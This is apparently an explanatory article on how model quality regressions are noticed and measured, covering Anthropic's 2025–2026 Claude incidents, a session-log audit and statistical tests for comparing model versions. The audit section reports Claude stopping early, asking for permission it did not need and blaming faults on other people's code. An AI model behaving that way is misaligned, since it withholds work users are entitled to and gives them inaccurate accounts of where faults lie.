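Misrouting a small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends many. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, independently of one another, someone who sends 44 has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice the errors were not independent, because once a request had reached the wrong server, its follow-ups usually went there too. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

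On 25 August Anthropic introduced a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A few users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in replies, and some received code with obvious syntax errors. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining bug was in the step that chooses the next token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. With certain settings, this method could return completely wrong results and even drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault by accident, and engineers removed it on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12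 September after noticing matching complaints from users. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4.

Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It admits its evaluations did not capture the degradation users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that makes a syntax error can read the error message, correct the line and still pass the final test. A benchmark that scores only the result counts this as a success, although a user would have seen the mistake and waited for the fix.

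The earlier formula, $\delta(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, shows how little unexpected behaviour can change a benchmark's average. For the routing error, $\delta$ started at 0.008, and Claude's ability to recover would have kept $\mu_1$ close to $\mu_0$. Even if misrouted requests had succeeded 20 percentage points less often, the average would have fallen by only 0.16 points at first. In the worst hour it would have fallen by 3.2 points, but only on a benchmark whose requests went through the same routing as real users' requests. At the time, Anthropic did not run its quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

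Users began reporting worse answers in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and finished extending it across its own platform on 16 September.

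The company then developed evaluations that could better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating users' reports.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The following spring, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes, this time in the product built around the model. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

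On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting governs how long the model thinks before it acts, and at high effort it sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence on most tasks at medium effort, but much shorter waits. The benchmarks had detected the loss, and Anthropic had judged it acceptable. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, though most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the high setting as the default on 7 April and called the change the wrong tradeoff.

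On 26 March, Anthropic released an update that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it on every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour, so a benchmark that runs each task without a break would not trigger it. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

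On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, which are actions such as opening a file or running a program, and no more than 100 in a final response unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

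If that means 3 percentage points, many benchmarks would be too small to detect such a drop reliably. Anthropic has not published the size of the evaluation or how many others it ran, and with enough evaluations, some scores will fall by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation because two models' scores dropped, but both drops were on the same evaluation, so they are not fully independent evidence.

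Users had been looking for the cause themselves long before this. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes them swapping anecdotes, prompts and benchmark results across several websites. Many suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model to save computing power. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, rejected that explanation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, writes that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame. Anthropic gave its full explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after it changed the default effort. Willison (2026) wrote the next day that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", although nothing in Anthropic's account supports the users' main theory about the cause.

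Outside measurements did not settle how bad the decline was. Nolan cites the head of the security company TrustedSec, whose team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. She also cites tests by Veracode, another security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. TrustedSec tracked defects and completed tasks, while Veracode compared different models on one kind of flaw. Neither figure isolates the effect of Anthropic's three changes.

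Anthropic promised to evaluate every change to the system prompt separately on each model, and to introduce any change that might reduce intelligence gradually. It also wanted more of its employees to use the public version of Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that staff had been using different versions from customers.

### The audit of 6,852 session files

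The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD. She published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to TechRadar, she said that every senior engineer on her team had reported similar experiences. The developer Ben Vanik (2026) explains in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* that the logs were his and that Claude produced the analysis. It measured how Claude worked, regardless of whether the code was correct.

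| | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Claude had begun editing code before studying the code around it, rather than after, and Vanik was stopping it more often. A test of finished code would measure these changes in behaviour only indirectly.

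InfoQ finds that the symptoms in the audit align closely with the three causes Anthropic identified, but the dates fit less well. The table ends three days before Anthropic released the reasoning bug, and the logs end on 1 April, two weeks before the length limit. Of the three causes, only the lower default effort could have affected the figures in the table, and most of the fall in reading happened before that change. In the week of 16 February, Claude was already down to reading 2.8 files per edit.

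In his reply to the audit, Cherny pointed to Anthropic's earlier introduction, on 9 February, of Opus 4.6, which by default sets its own thinking time. The audit may therefore have detected an intended difference between two models, which Anthropic does not count among its errors. Cherny also objected to the audit's claim that Claude was thinking less. Anthropic had begun hiding the model's reasoning from users, so the absence of reasoning from the saved files did not mean that the model had stopped reasoning. Vanik had tried to account for this by estimating the length of the hidden reasoning from another field in the files. The objection does not affect the counts of reads and edits.

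Some of the change in Claude's habits could come from changes in what Vanik asked it to do. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March he expanded to five to ten or more sessions at a time, across ten projects. The percentages in the table imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and 15,000 in the last.

The most widely repeated figure is the weakest. Vanik wrote a script that stepped in whenever Claude tried to stop early, asked needlessly for permission or blamed a fault on somebody else's code. It stepped in 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he wrote the script in response to this behaviour and added each phrase after a particular incident, so the count was almost certain to rise. A fair test would have applied the finished list of phrases to held-out sessions from both periods.

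### Failures of coverage, sensitivity and judgement

In all three incidents, people noticed something wrong while the companies' metrics still looked acceptable. They varied in how well they understood the problem. ChatGPT's users identified sycophancy within days, but Claude's users could only say that the answers had got worse, and their theories about the cause were mostly wrong.

These problems reached users for different reasons. OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines discouraged the behaviour, its staff had discussed the risk, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. This gap was avoidable, and the argument that benchmarks miss what nobody has thought of does not explain it. A narrow set of evaluations missed the effect of the length limit, but a broader set detected it. Catching the routing error required tests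 on the live servers, and catching the reasoning bug required a test with a long pause. The evaluations worked for the lower default effort, but Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind the change.

Benchmarks could in principle have caught all of these differences, but it is much easier to see which test was missing once the fault is known. Before March 2026, there was no particular reason to leave a coding session idle for an hour and then score what followed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the difficulty in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Claude had begun to start its answers with "certainly", so the company built an evaluation that counted the word, but he asked what would happen if the model switched to "definitely". Anthropic had hundreds of such evaluations by then, and he still found no substitute for people using the model.

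### What incident reports leave out

These cases cannot show how often people notice a difference, because a harmful change is likely to lead to a public postmortem only if evaluations miss it and users notice it. If evaluations catch it before release, the company can quietly drop it, and if nobody catches it, there is nothing to report. The record therefore makes human perception look more reliable than it is and evaluations look less reliable than they are. Even if people missed most differences and evaluations caught most of them, we would still expect all three incidents to be ones where people noticed what the metrics missed.

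In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex, which had been growing since mid-September. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that neither the staff's own use nor the main product metrics had immediately revealed a problem. A dedicated team spent a week proposing explanations and testing them one by one. It found several small causes rather than a single large one, including slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

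The team also missed a fault that *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer Fitch, traces to a version released on 1 October. That version changed the settings passed to programs that Codex launched. Fitch explains elsewhere that the change produced no obvious error message because the system fell back to another way of working. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than three months after the release, and the fault might never have been recorded if he had not investigated.

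Users can also complain when nothing has changed. In an online discussion on frontpage, a developer of a consumer AI product recalled announcing improvements that had not reached users, who immediately wrote in to praise them. The developer had also found that heavy users always say a model is getting worse, even when every available statistic contradicts them. Their projects may have grown more complicated, or their expectations may have risen. Lex Fridman suggested rising expectations in the interview with Amodei, comparing this to how people marvel at Wi-Fi on an aeroplane and soon complain about its speed.

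A benchmark can help distinguish a real decline from an imagined one if it tests the product people are using. In August 2024, many people believed that Anthropic had weakened Claude 3.5 Sonnet. aider's *Sonnet seems as good as ever* (2024) plotted every comparable run of the coding tool's code-editing benchmark since the model's launch and found no noteworthy decline beyond the usual variation of about 2% either way. The benchmark ran through the API, and the article warned that it would not capture changes to Anthropic's chat website. The same method would have missed all three Claude Code faults in 2026, because none of them affected the API.

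The company MarginLab avoids that problem by testing Claude Code itself every day, but someone who helped create the coding benchmark SWE-bench objected in the frontpage discussion that it appeared to use only 50 tasks, once a day. If about half the tasks succeed, the margin of error on a day's score is 14 percentage points either way. Combining the runs from the four days the length limit was in place would have narrowed the margin to about 7 points, still more than twice the 3% drop that Anthropic eventually found.

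## Statistical tests that detect a difference without describing it

A two-sample test takes a set of responses from each of two models and assesses whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same distribution. This formalises the kind of judgement Claude's users made when they noticed that its answers had got worse but could not say how. Nobody has to specify a behaviour first, so the test can in principle detect differences that no benchmark designer has thought of.

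### Model Equality Testing, step by step

Many developers rent a model from a company that runs it on its own servers. The company may quantize the model (store it at lower precision), watermark its output or train it further, all without telling its customers. Gao and colleagues designed Model Equality Testing for a customer who has responses from a trusted copy and wants to know whether the rented model behaves the same way. The test has four steps:

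1. Choose some prompts and draw the same number of responses from each model, with the same sampling settings.
2. Score the similarity of pairs of responses to the same prompt with a kernel, a function that takes two texts and returns a higher number the more alike they are.
3. Compare the average similarity of two responses from the same model with the average similarity of two responses from different models.
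4. Pool the responses, deal them at random into two new sets, and repeat the calculation many times. The p-value is the share of these reshuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

If the models are identical, randomly reshuffling the labels that show which model produced each response should give gaps similar to the real one. An analyst who can sample freely from the trusted copy can instead compare that copy with itself many times to see how large a gap chance produces. Gao and colleagues used this second method in their main experiments and found the same trends with reshuffling.

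The gap in step 3 is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For a single prompt it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

where $k$ is the kernel, $y_P$ and $y_P'$ are two independent responses from one model, and $y_Q$ and $y_Q'$ are two from the other. With several prompts, the test averages over them. The kernel that worked best was also one of the simplest. It is related to the Hamming distance and counts the positions at which two responses have the same token:

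$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y_i'\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and shorter responses are padded to reach it.

Suppose we ask two models to recommend a drink, four times each. Model A answers "Try tea" three times and "Try coffee" once. Model B answers "Have tea" three times and "Have coffee" once. Model A's answers form six pairs. Three of these pairs match in both words and three match only in "Try", so the average similarity is 1.5. Model B's average is also 1.5. Of the 16 pairs that take one answer from each model, ten match in the second word and none in the first, which gives an average of 0.625. The estimated MMD is therefore

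$$1.5 + 1.5 - 2 \times 0.625 = 1.75$$

There are 70 ways to split eight answers into two sets of four. Only the original division and the same division with the two sets swapped give a value as high as 1.75, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. A benchmark that scored whether a model recommended tea would have given both models 75%.

### What a kernel can miss

That benchmark also corresponds to a kernel, which returns 1 if both responses recommend tea and 0 otherwise. If the models recommend tea at rates $p$ and $q$, the MMD is $p^2 + q^2 - 2pq$, or $(p-q)^2$. The same holds for a kernel based on whether an answer is correct. Such a test compares only the average that the benchmark reports, so it misses the same differences.

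The Hamming kernel uses much more of the text but depends only on how often each token appears at each position. For example, one model might answer "hot tea" or "iced coffee" with equal probability, while another answers "hot coffee" or "iced tea" with equal probability. Both begin with "hot" half the time and end with "tea" half the time, so the MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer.

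A kernel that returns 1 only for identical responses would detect this difference, because two answers from the same model would match half the time and answers from different models would never match, giving an MMD of 1. This kernel is universal, meaning that its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so it will detect any difference given enough samples. With responses of 50 tokens, however, a small sample may contain no two identical responses, and then the kernel returns zero for every pair. The Hamming kernel lacks this guarantee but makes better use of a few hundred responses.

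### Results in 2024

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on open models they had altered themselves. They asked each model to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages, in five languages, and compared the altered copy with the original. With an average of ten responses per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%, though its power varied widely between models.

| Model | Watermarked | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
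|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

When the researchers compared these models with themselves, the test wrongly reported a difference 5% to 7% of the time. It was therefore no better than chance at detecting the 8-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B. The copy may have been almost identical to the original, or it may have differed in ways that this kernel detects poorly.

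The test also detected the effects of training on an unrelated subject. The researchers trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code but still tested it with Wikipedia passages. After one pass through the examples, which made 42 small adjustments to the model, the test detected the change more than half the time. A developer who retrains a model for one purpose therefore has reason to check its behaviour in other areas.

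In the summer of 2024 they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one of four Llama models from Meta, served by one of nine companies. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's model, and 11 of the 31 did. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

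### Partial substitution and honest variation

A company that wants to save money without being caught can send only some requests to a cheaper model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed responses from a full-precision model with responses from its 8-bit copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the responses, the Hamming test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no better than chance.

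The formula explains why the power falls so fast. If a share $\rho$ of responses comes from the substitute, every average feature of the mixture moves only $\rho$ of the way towards the substitute's, and the MMD is a squared distance:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,\,(1-\rho)P + \rho Q) = \rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)$$

When 20% of responses are substituted, the signal is one twenty-fifth of its full size, so the test requires roughly 25 times as many responses. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests, which would have reduced the signal by a factor of more than 15,000.

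Cai and colleagues also found power below 20% on smaller models, even when the 8-bit copy completely replaced the original. The table above gives 79% for one such model and 8% for another, so the choice of model could account for much of the disagreement. Benchmarks did little to distinguish the copies from the originals. Lower precision changed the general-knowledge scores of five models by less than half a point, although one model's mathematics score fell from 20% to 15%.

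Their other objection is that companies run the same model on different software, which can change its output and trigger the test. They cite the distance that the 2024 audit measured for Together AI, a reputable provider, but Together AI passed every test in that audit. Their own experiment is better evidence. They set several services and a local copy to always choose the most probable token, and across 100 prompts the services' outputs never exactly matched the local ones. If software changes the distribution of responses, the test is right to report a difference, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the company had swapped the model.

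Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a study from TokenRhythm Technologies, tackle both problems. They treat as honest any service that runs the advertised model under one of 16 to 19 plausible configurations, with different temperatures, precisions, default instructions or penalties for repetition. The auditor needs a local copy of the model and uses it to calculate how surprising each response is:

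$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token at position $t$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the local copy gives it. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal that the copy would produce at that position. The temperature $T$ controls how random the sampling is. The auditor picks the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, which removes most shifts that affect every response alike. The auditor then flags the service if more responses still score above 3 than an honest configuration would normally produce.

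With 200 requests, this method flagged each of 26 real, apparently honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a substitute handled 10% of requests, the method's power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. An adapted version of the Hamming test, with its threshold raised to tolerate the same honest configurations, had no power in the comparisons that included it. The new method did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model, running on the developer's own platform and giving long responses. In that case, its power never exceeded 7%.

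The result depends on which variations the auditor allows. If repetition penalties were not allowed, the method would have flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits on short responses. The method also works only for models whose weights the auditor can obtain. It checks for individual responses that the advertised model would be unlikely to produce. A new version that gave compliments in 7% of its responses instead of 5% would probably pass, because the old version might have produced any of those compliments too.

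### Guessing the model behind a single text

Model Equality Testing compares sets of responses. Guessing which model wrote one particular response is harder, and the difficulty depends on the total variation distance between the models:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

If each of two models is equally likely to have written a response, the best possible guesser is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}$.

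Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models from different companies and trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each. It identified the model behind new responses 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Models within one family were harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% by chance. For pairs of sizes, it ranged from 63% to 86%.

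Length and formatting explain little of the classifier's accuracy. With four small models from different companies, accuracy was 96.3%. It fell to 93.0% when the researchers told the models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text without lists or bold type. Word choice explains more. After the researchers removed punctuation from the five chat models' responses and shuffled the words into random order, a classifier was still 88.9% accurate. Accuracy fell to 39.1% when they shuffled the letters as well. A classifier given only the first token of the chat models' responses was around 50% accurate.

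Models leave weaker traces when they edit somebody else's writing. *Beyond Via* (2026) trained classifiers on academic abstracts that different models had polished. The classifiers identified the correct model about 80% to 90% of the time when choosing between two, and about 60% of the time when choosing among four.

Models that differ only in precision are even harder to tell apart from a single response. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The Hamming test, however, had detected the 8-bit copy of Llama-3 70B every time from 250 responses. The experiments used different prompts and temperatures, so the results are not directly comparable, but a set of responses can reveal a difference that is undetectable in a single response.

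Since then, general-purpose models have become able to name a text's source without special training. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, without giving them a list of candidates. When the text came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, the three best detectors named the right company about 98% of the time or more. But the best of them, Claude Fable 5.2, named the exact model for only 10.7% of all the texts, and for one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

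These low figures mean that this approach cannot yet replace a direct comparison of two versions. They do not prove that successive versions write alike, because a detector can hardly name a model that is too new to appear in its training data. The detectors' explanations also include habits that few readers would notice. GPT models tended to leave out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude put spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixed curly and straight quotation marks.

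No published study appears to have asked people to name which of several models wrote a text. In the closest experiments, people judged whether the writer was a person or a machine. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news articles from 1,054 participants, who could not reliably tell human writing from the output of any of six models. Practised readers do much better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), a majority vote among expert readers was right about all 60 articles in a batch where half came from Claude.

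One of those experts did worse on Claude's articles than on GPT-4o's. This reader had never used Claude, relied heavily on a mental list of words typical of AI, and did not know which words Claude overuses. Three other experts who were new to Claude did not have this problem. People can evidently learn how AI models tend to write, and perhaps how particular models do, but telling AI writing from human writing is a different task from telling apart two versions of the same model.

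### Compressed models that keep their scores

Quantization and other forms of compression can change many of a model's answers on a benchmark while barely changing its score. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared compressed models with the originals question by question. They counted "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

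Compression slightly disturbs the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, which changes the answer mostly when the top two options were close. They are closer, on average, when the model is wrong, which helps explain why so many wrong answers become right. In one 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the originally correct answers to a general-knowledge test changed, compared with 13.2% of the incorrect ones. If the original had got 600 of 1,000 questions right, the copy would lose 30 of those and change 53 of the 400 wrong answers. With four options per question, somewhat more than a third of those 53 changes would be to the right answer, a gain of about 20. Accuracy would fall by only one percentage point, although 50 answers had switched between right and wrong.

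Whether users would notice is less certain. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' answers to 80 two-part questions. The original Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10, and its six compressed copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. But two compressed copies of the smaller Llama 2 13B scored about 0.3 points higher than their original, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could explain much of the larger model's losses. All six of its copies scored lower, but they were compared with the same original score, so if the original happened to score too high, every copy would look worse. The researchers also read the answers and found the compressed copies clearly worse, but they acknowledge that this judgement was subjective and that flips are only a warning.

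Later work confirms that the cancellation is common. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original on a given task. The typical share of questions that only one of the two models got right was about five times the typical change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of those.

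Some answers change even without compression, because a server's calculations depend slightly on which requests it processes together. A study of compression therefore needs a noise floor, a measure of how much answers vary without it. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) obtains one by running the uncompressed model again with the questions grouped and ordered differently. Compression can also alter a model before any answer changes. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) compressed models that answer questions about images. Only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped, but the models' underlying scores for "yes" and "no" could still shift towards the scores they gave when the researchers replaced the picture with an average one.

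An analyst who can see a model's token probabilities can use the total variation distance to estimate directly how many of its choices have changed. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured this on 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions at which the most probable token changed was typically 1.05 times the distance. A distance of 0.04 therefore means that about 4% of the model's top choices have changed, and those changes may be improvements or not.

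### What a result leaves open

A test that finds nothing does not show that two models are the same, since it may simply have had too few responses. To support a claim of equivalence, Singh recommends declaring in advance how large a difference in accuracy would be acceptable, and then testing whether the true difference is smaller. If the models disagree on a share $p_d$ of questions and the acceptable margin is $m$, the number of questions needed is

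$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, p_d}{m^2}$$

At the typical disagreement rate of 12%, showing that two models' accuracies are within 2 percentage points of each other takes about 1,855 questions. This assumes that their true accuracy is equal, and gives 80% power at the 5% level. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had declared a margin within which the two would count as equivalent.

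The difference a test detects may be trivial. With enough responses, some of the tests that Gao and colleagues tried distinguished 32-bit models from their 16-bit versions every time, although the Hamming test did this poorly. Few users would care about that difference. The size of the MMD is only a rough guide to how important a difference is. On a set of programming problems, it explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints.

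Some of the mismatches occur because accuracy fails to capture a real difference that the MMD detects. In one comparison, two versions of a Llama model had similar accuracy, both solving fewer than 10% of the problems, but the MMD between them was large. One wrote plausible code that did not work, and the other produced strings of exclamation marks.

Gao and colleagues had to read the responses to see this, as they did for Perplexity's failed audits. One prompt asked the models to continue a passage about a book of interviews. Three responses from Perplexity all gave the publisher and date as St. Martin's Press, 1988, whereas those from Meta's model varied. The researchers suggest that Perplexity's version was less random than the original. The p-value shows only that the two versions differ, so this explanation would need its own test.

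## Generating descriptions of a difference and testing them on new responses

After a two-sample test, people still have to work out what the difference is and check their explanation. Language models can do both. One model, the proposer, reads responses from the two versions and describes how they seem to differ. Another, the judge, checks that description against responses the proposer was not given. Researchers call this kind of open-ended search model diffing.

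### Describing how two collections of text differ

The method began as a way to compare any two collections of text. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 five examples from each collection and had it complete a sentence that began "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so they repeated this with other examples until they had 60 descriptions.

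A description that suits ten examples may be wrong about thousands of others. The researchers therefore drew 400 pairs of texts, one from each collection, and had another model decide whether the text from group 1 fitted the description better. The score of a description $h$ was

$$\mathrm{CA}(h) = \Pr[\,x_1 \text{ fits } h \text{ better than } x_0\,]$$

where $x_1$ and $x_0$ are random texts from groups 1 and 0. This is the AUC under another name.

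The researchers tested the system on 54 datasets that people had already sorted into two groups and described. They counted a success if one of the system's five best descriptions was close to a human description. A mid-sized GPT-3 with no checking succeeded in 7% of cases. Checking its descriptions by ranking them with the score above raised this to 31%. Training the proposer for the task raised it to 61%, and using a larger proposer raised it to 76%.

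The system also found a difference that many researchers had overlooked in SUBJ, a dataset they used to test whether models could tell subjective sentences from objective ones. It described the two groups as film reviews and plot summaries, which is what the dataset's makers had collected.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added held-out data. The software saw only half of each collection, and crowd workers checked its findings on the other half. They measured the validity of a description as

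$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h,x)]$$

where $T(h,x)$ runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how certain people are that description $h$ fits text $x$. If $A$ and $B$ are the responses of two language models, $V$ is the gap between the rates at which they show a behaviour.

This study also planted differences, in 300 generated pairs of text collections that differed in two ways. One collection might be in English with more texts about sport, and the other in French with more about art. The software had to report the difference in topic and ignore the language. It was right 12% more often when it was given the goal of the comparison. A search without a goal tends to return the most conspicuous difference, so a change in a model's formatting could hide a subtler change in its advice.

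### VibeCheck and the limits of users' votes

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to pairs of chat models. It defines a difference, or "vibe", as an axis, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads both models' answers to a few prompts at a time and proposes axes. Two smaller models then judge which of two answers lies further along each axis. They judge each pair twice, with the order reversed, because judges often favour an answer for its position. The software discards an axis if the judges barely agree about it or if it hardly separates the models. GPT-4o then looks for new axes in the answers that the software still attributes to the wrong model.

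The main test used Chatbot Arena votes in which Llama-3-70b faced GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. Llama was funnier, used more bold type and more examples, and said less about ethics. According to the paper's abstract, the discovered traits predicted which model wrote an answer with 80% accuracy and which answer the voter preferred with 61%. The detailed results, which Dunlap (2026), in *So What's the Vibe?*, a doctoral dissertation, reprints unchanged, are less simple:

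| Traits | Accuracy in identifying the model | Accuracy in predicting the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered in one round | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| Discovered in three rounds | 80.3% | 59.3% |
| Ten common traits that GPT-4o listed in advance | 72.1% | 61.1% |

The 61% matches the result for the list written in advance. Two further rounds of discovery made the models much easier to tell apart but did not improve predictions of the votes.

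Part of the gap between 80% and 61% arises because the models were evenly matched. Arena ranked Llama-3-70b about level with these rivals. If two models each win half of their contests, someone who always knew which model wrote each answer could still predict only half of the votes. A set of traits can identify a model 80% of the time while its win rate stays near 50%, because users disagree about the traits, do not care about them, or like something about the other model just as much. An A/B test between two such models would find little or no difference.

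Votes are also hard to predict. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers about 50,000 votes by people in the UK and the US, reports that no method predicted more than about 66% of them from the conversations. One method had a language model explain people's choices and turned the explanations into features. These features made the predictions 1.4 points worse when the researchers scored them blind. The two studies used different votes, so the comparison is rough, but an accuracy of 61% is better than it looks if chance is 50% and the ceiling is 66%. Much of the gap may be due to votes being unpredictable rather than people being indifferent to these traits.

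Dunlap and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Llama-3-405B on only the mathematics problems that both models had solved, so any benchmark that marked final answers would have given each of them 100%. The discovered traits still identified which model had written a response 97% of the time. Llama put its steps under headings and explained them at needless length.

The proposer misses some differences that people notice. In an earlier study, 200 annotators compared GPT-3.5's answers with human ones and arrived at ten characteristic differences. VibeCheck found eight of them but missed GPT-3.5's tendencies to make up facts and to keep strictly to the question. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o missed these because they are weaknesses of GPT models in general. They also found that repeated runs can produce different traits.

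### One hypothesis from start to finish

Pope and colleagues built a stricter procedure for developers who have changed a model and want to know what else changed with it. One of their hypotheses comes from a test of knowledge editing, which changes individual facts by directly altering a few of the numbers that make up a model. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B new answers to ten questions, including that a man called Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died, and that a man called Mohammad Naseem was in Tajikistan when he died.

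The procedure starts with a prompt bank, a large set of prompts divided by topic. Here the bank was BOLD, which contains the first six to nine words of 23,679 Wikipedia sentences. Software sorted these by meaning into 50 groups, one of which seems to have been mainly about film and television actors. The original and edited models then completed the sentences in each group with the same sampling settings, writing at most 112 tokens each time.

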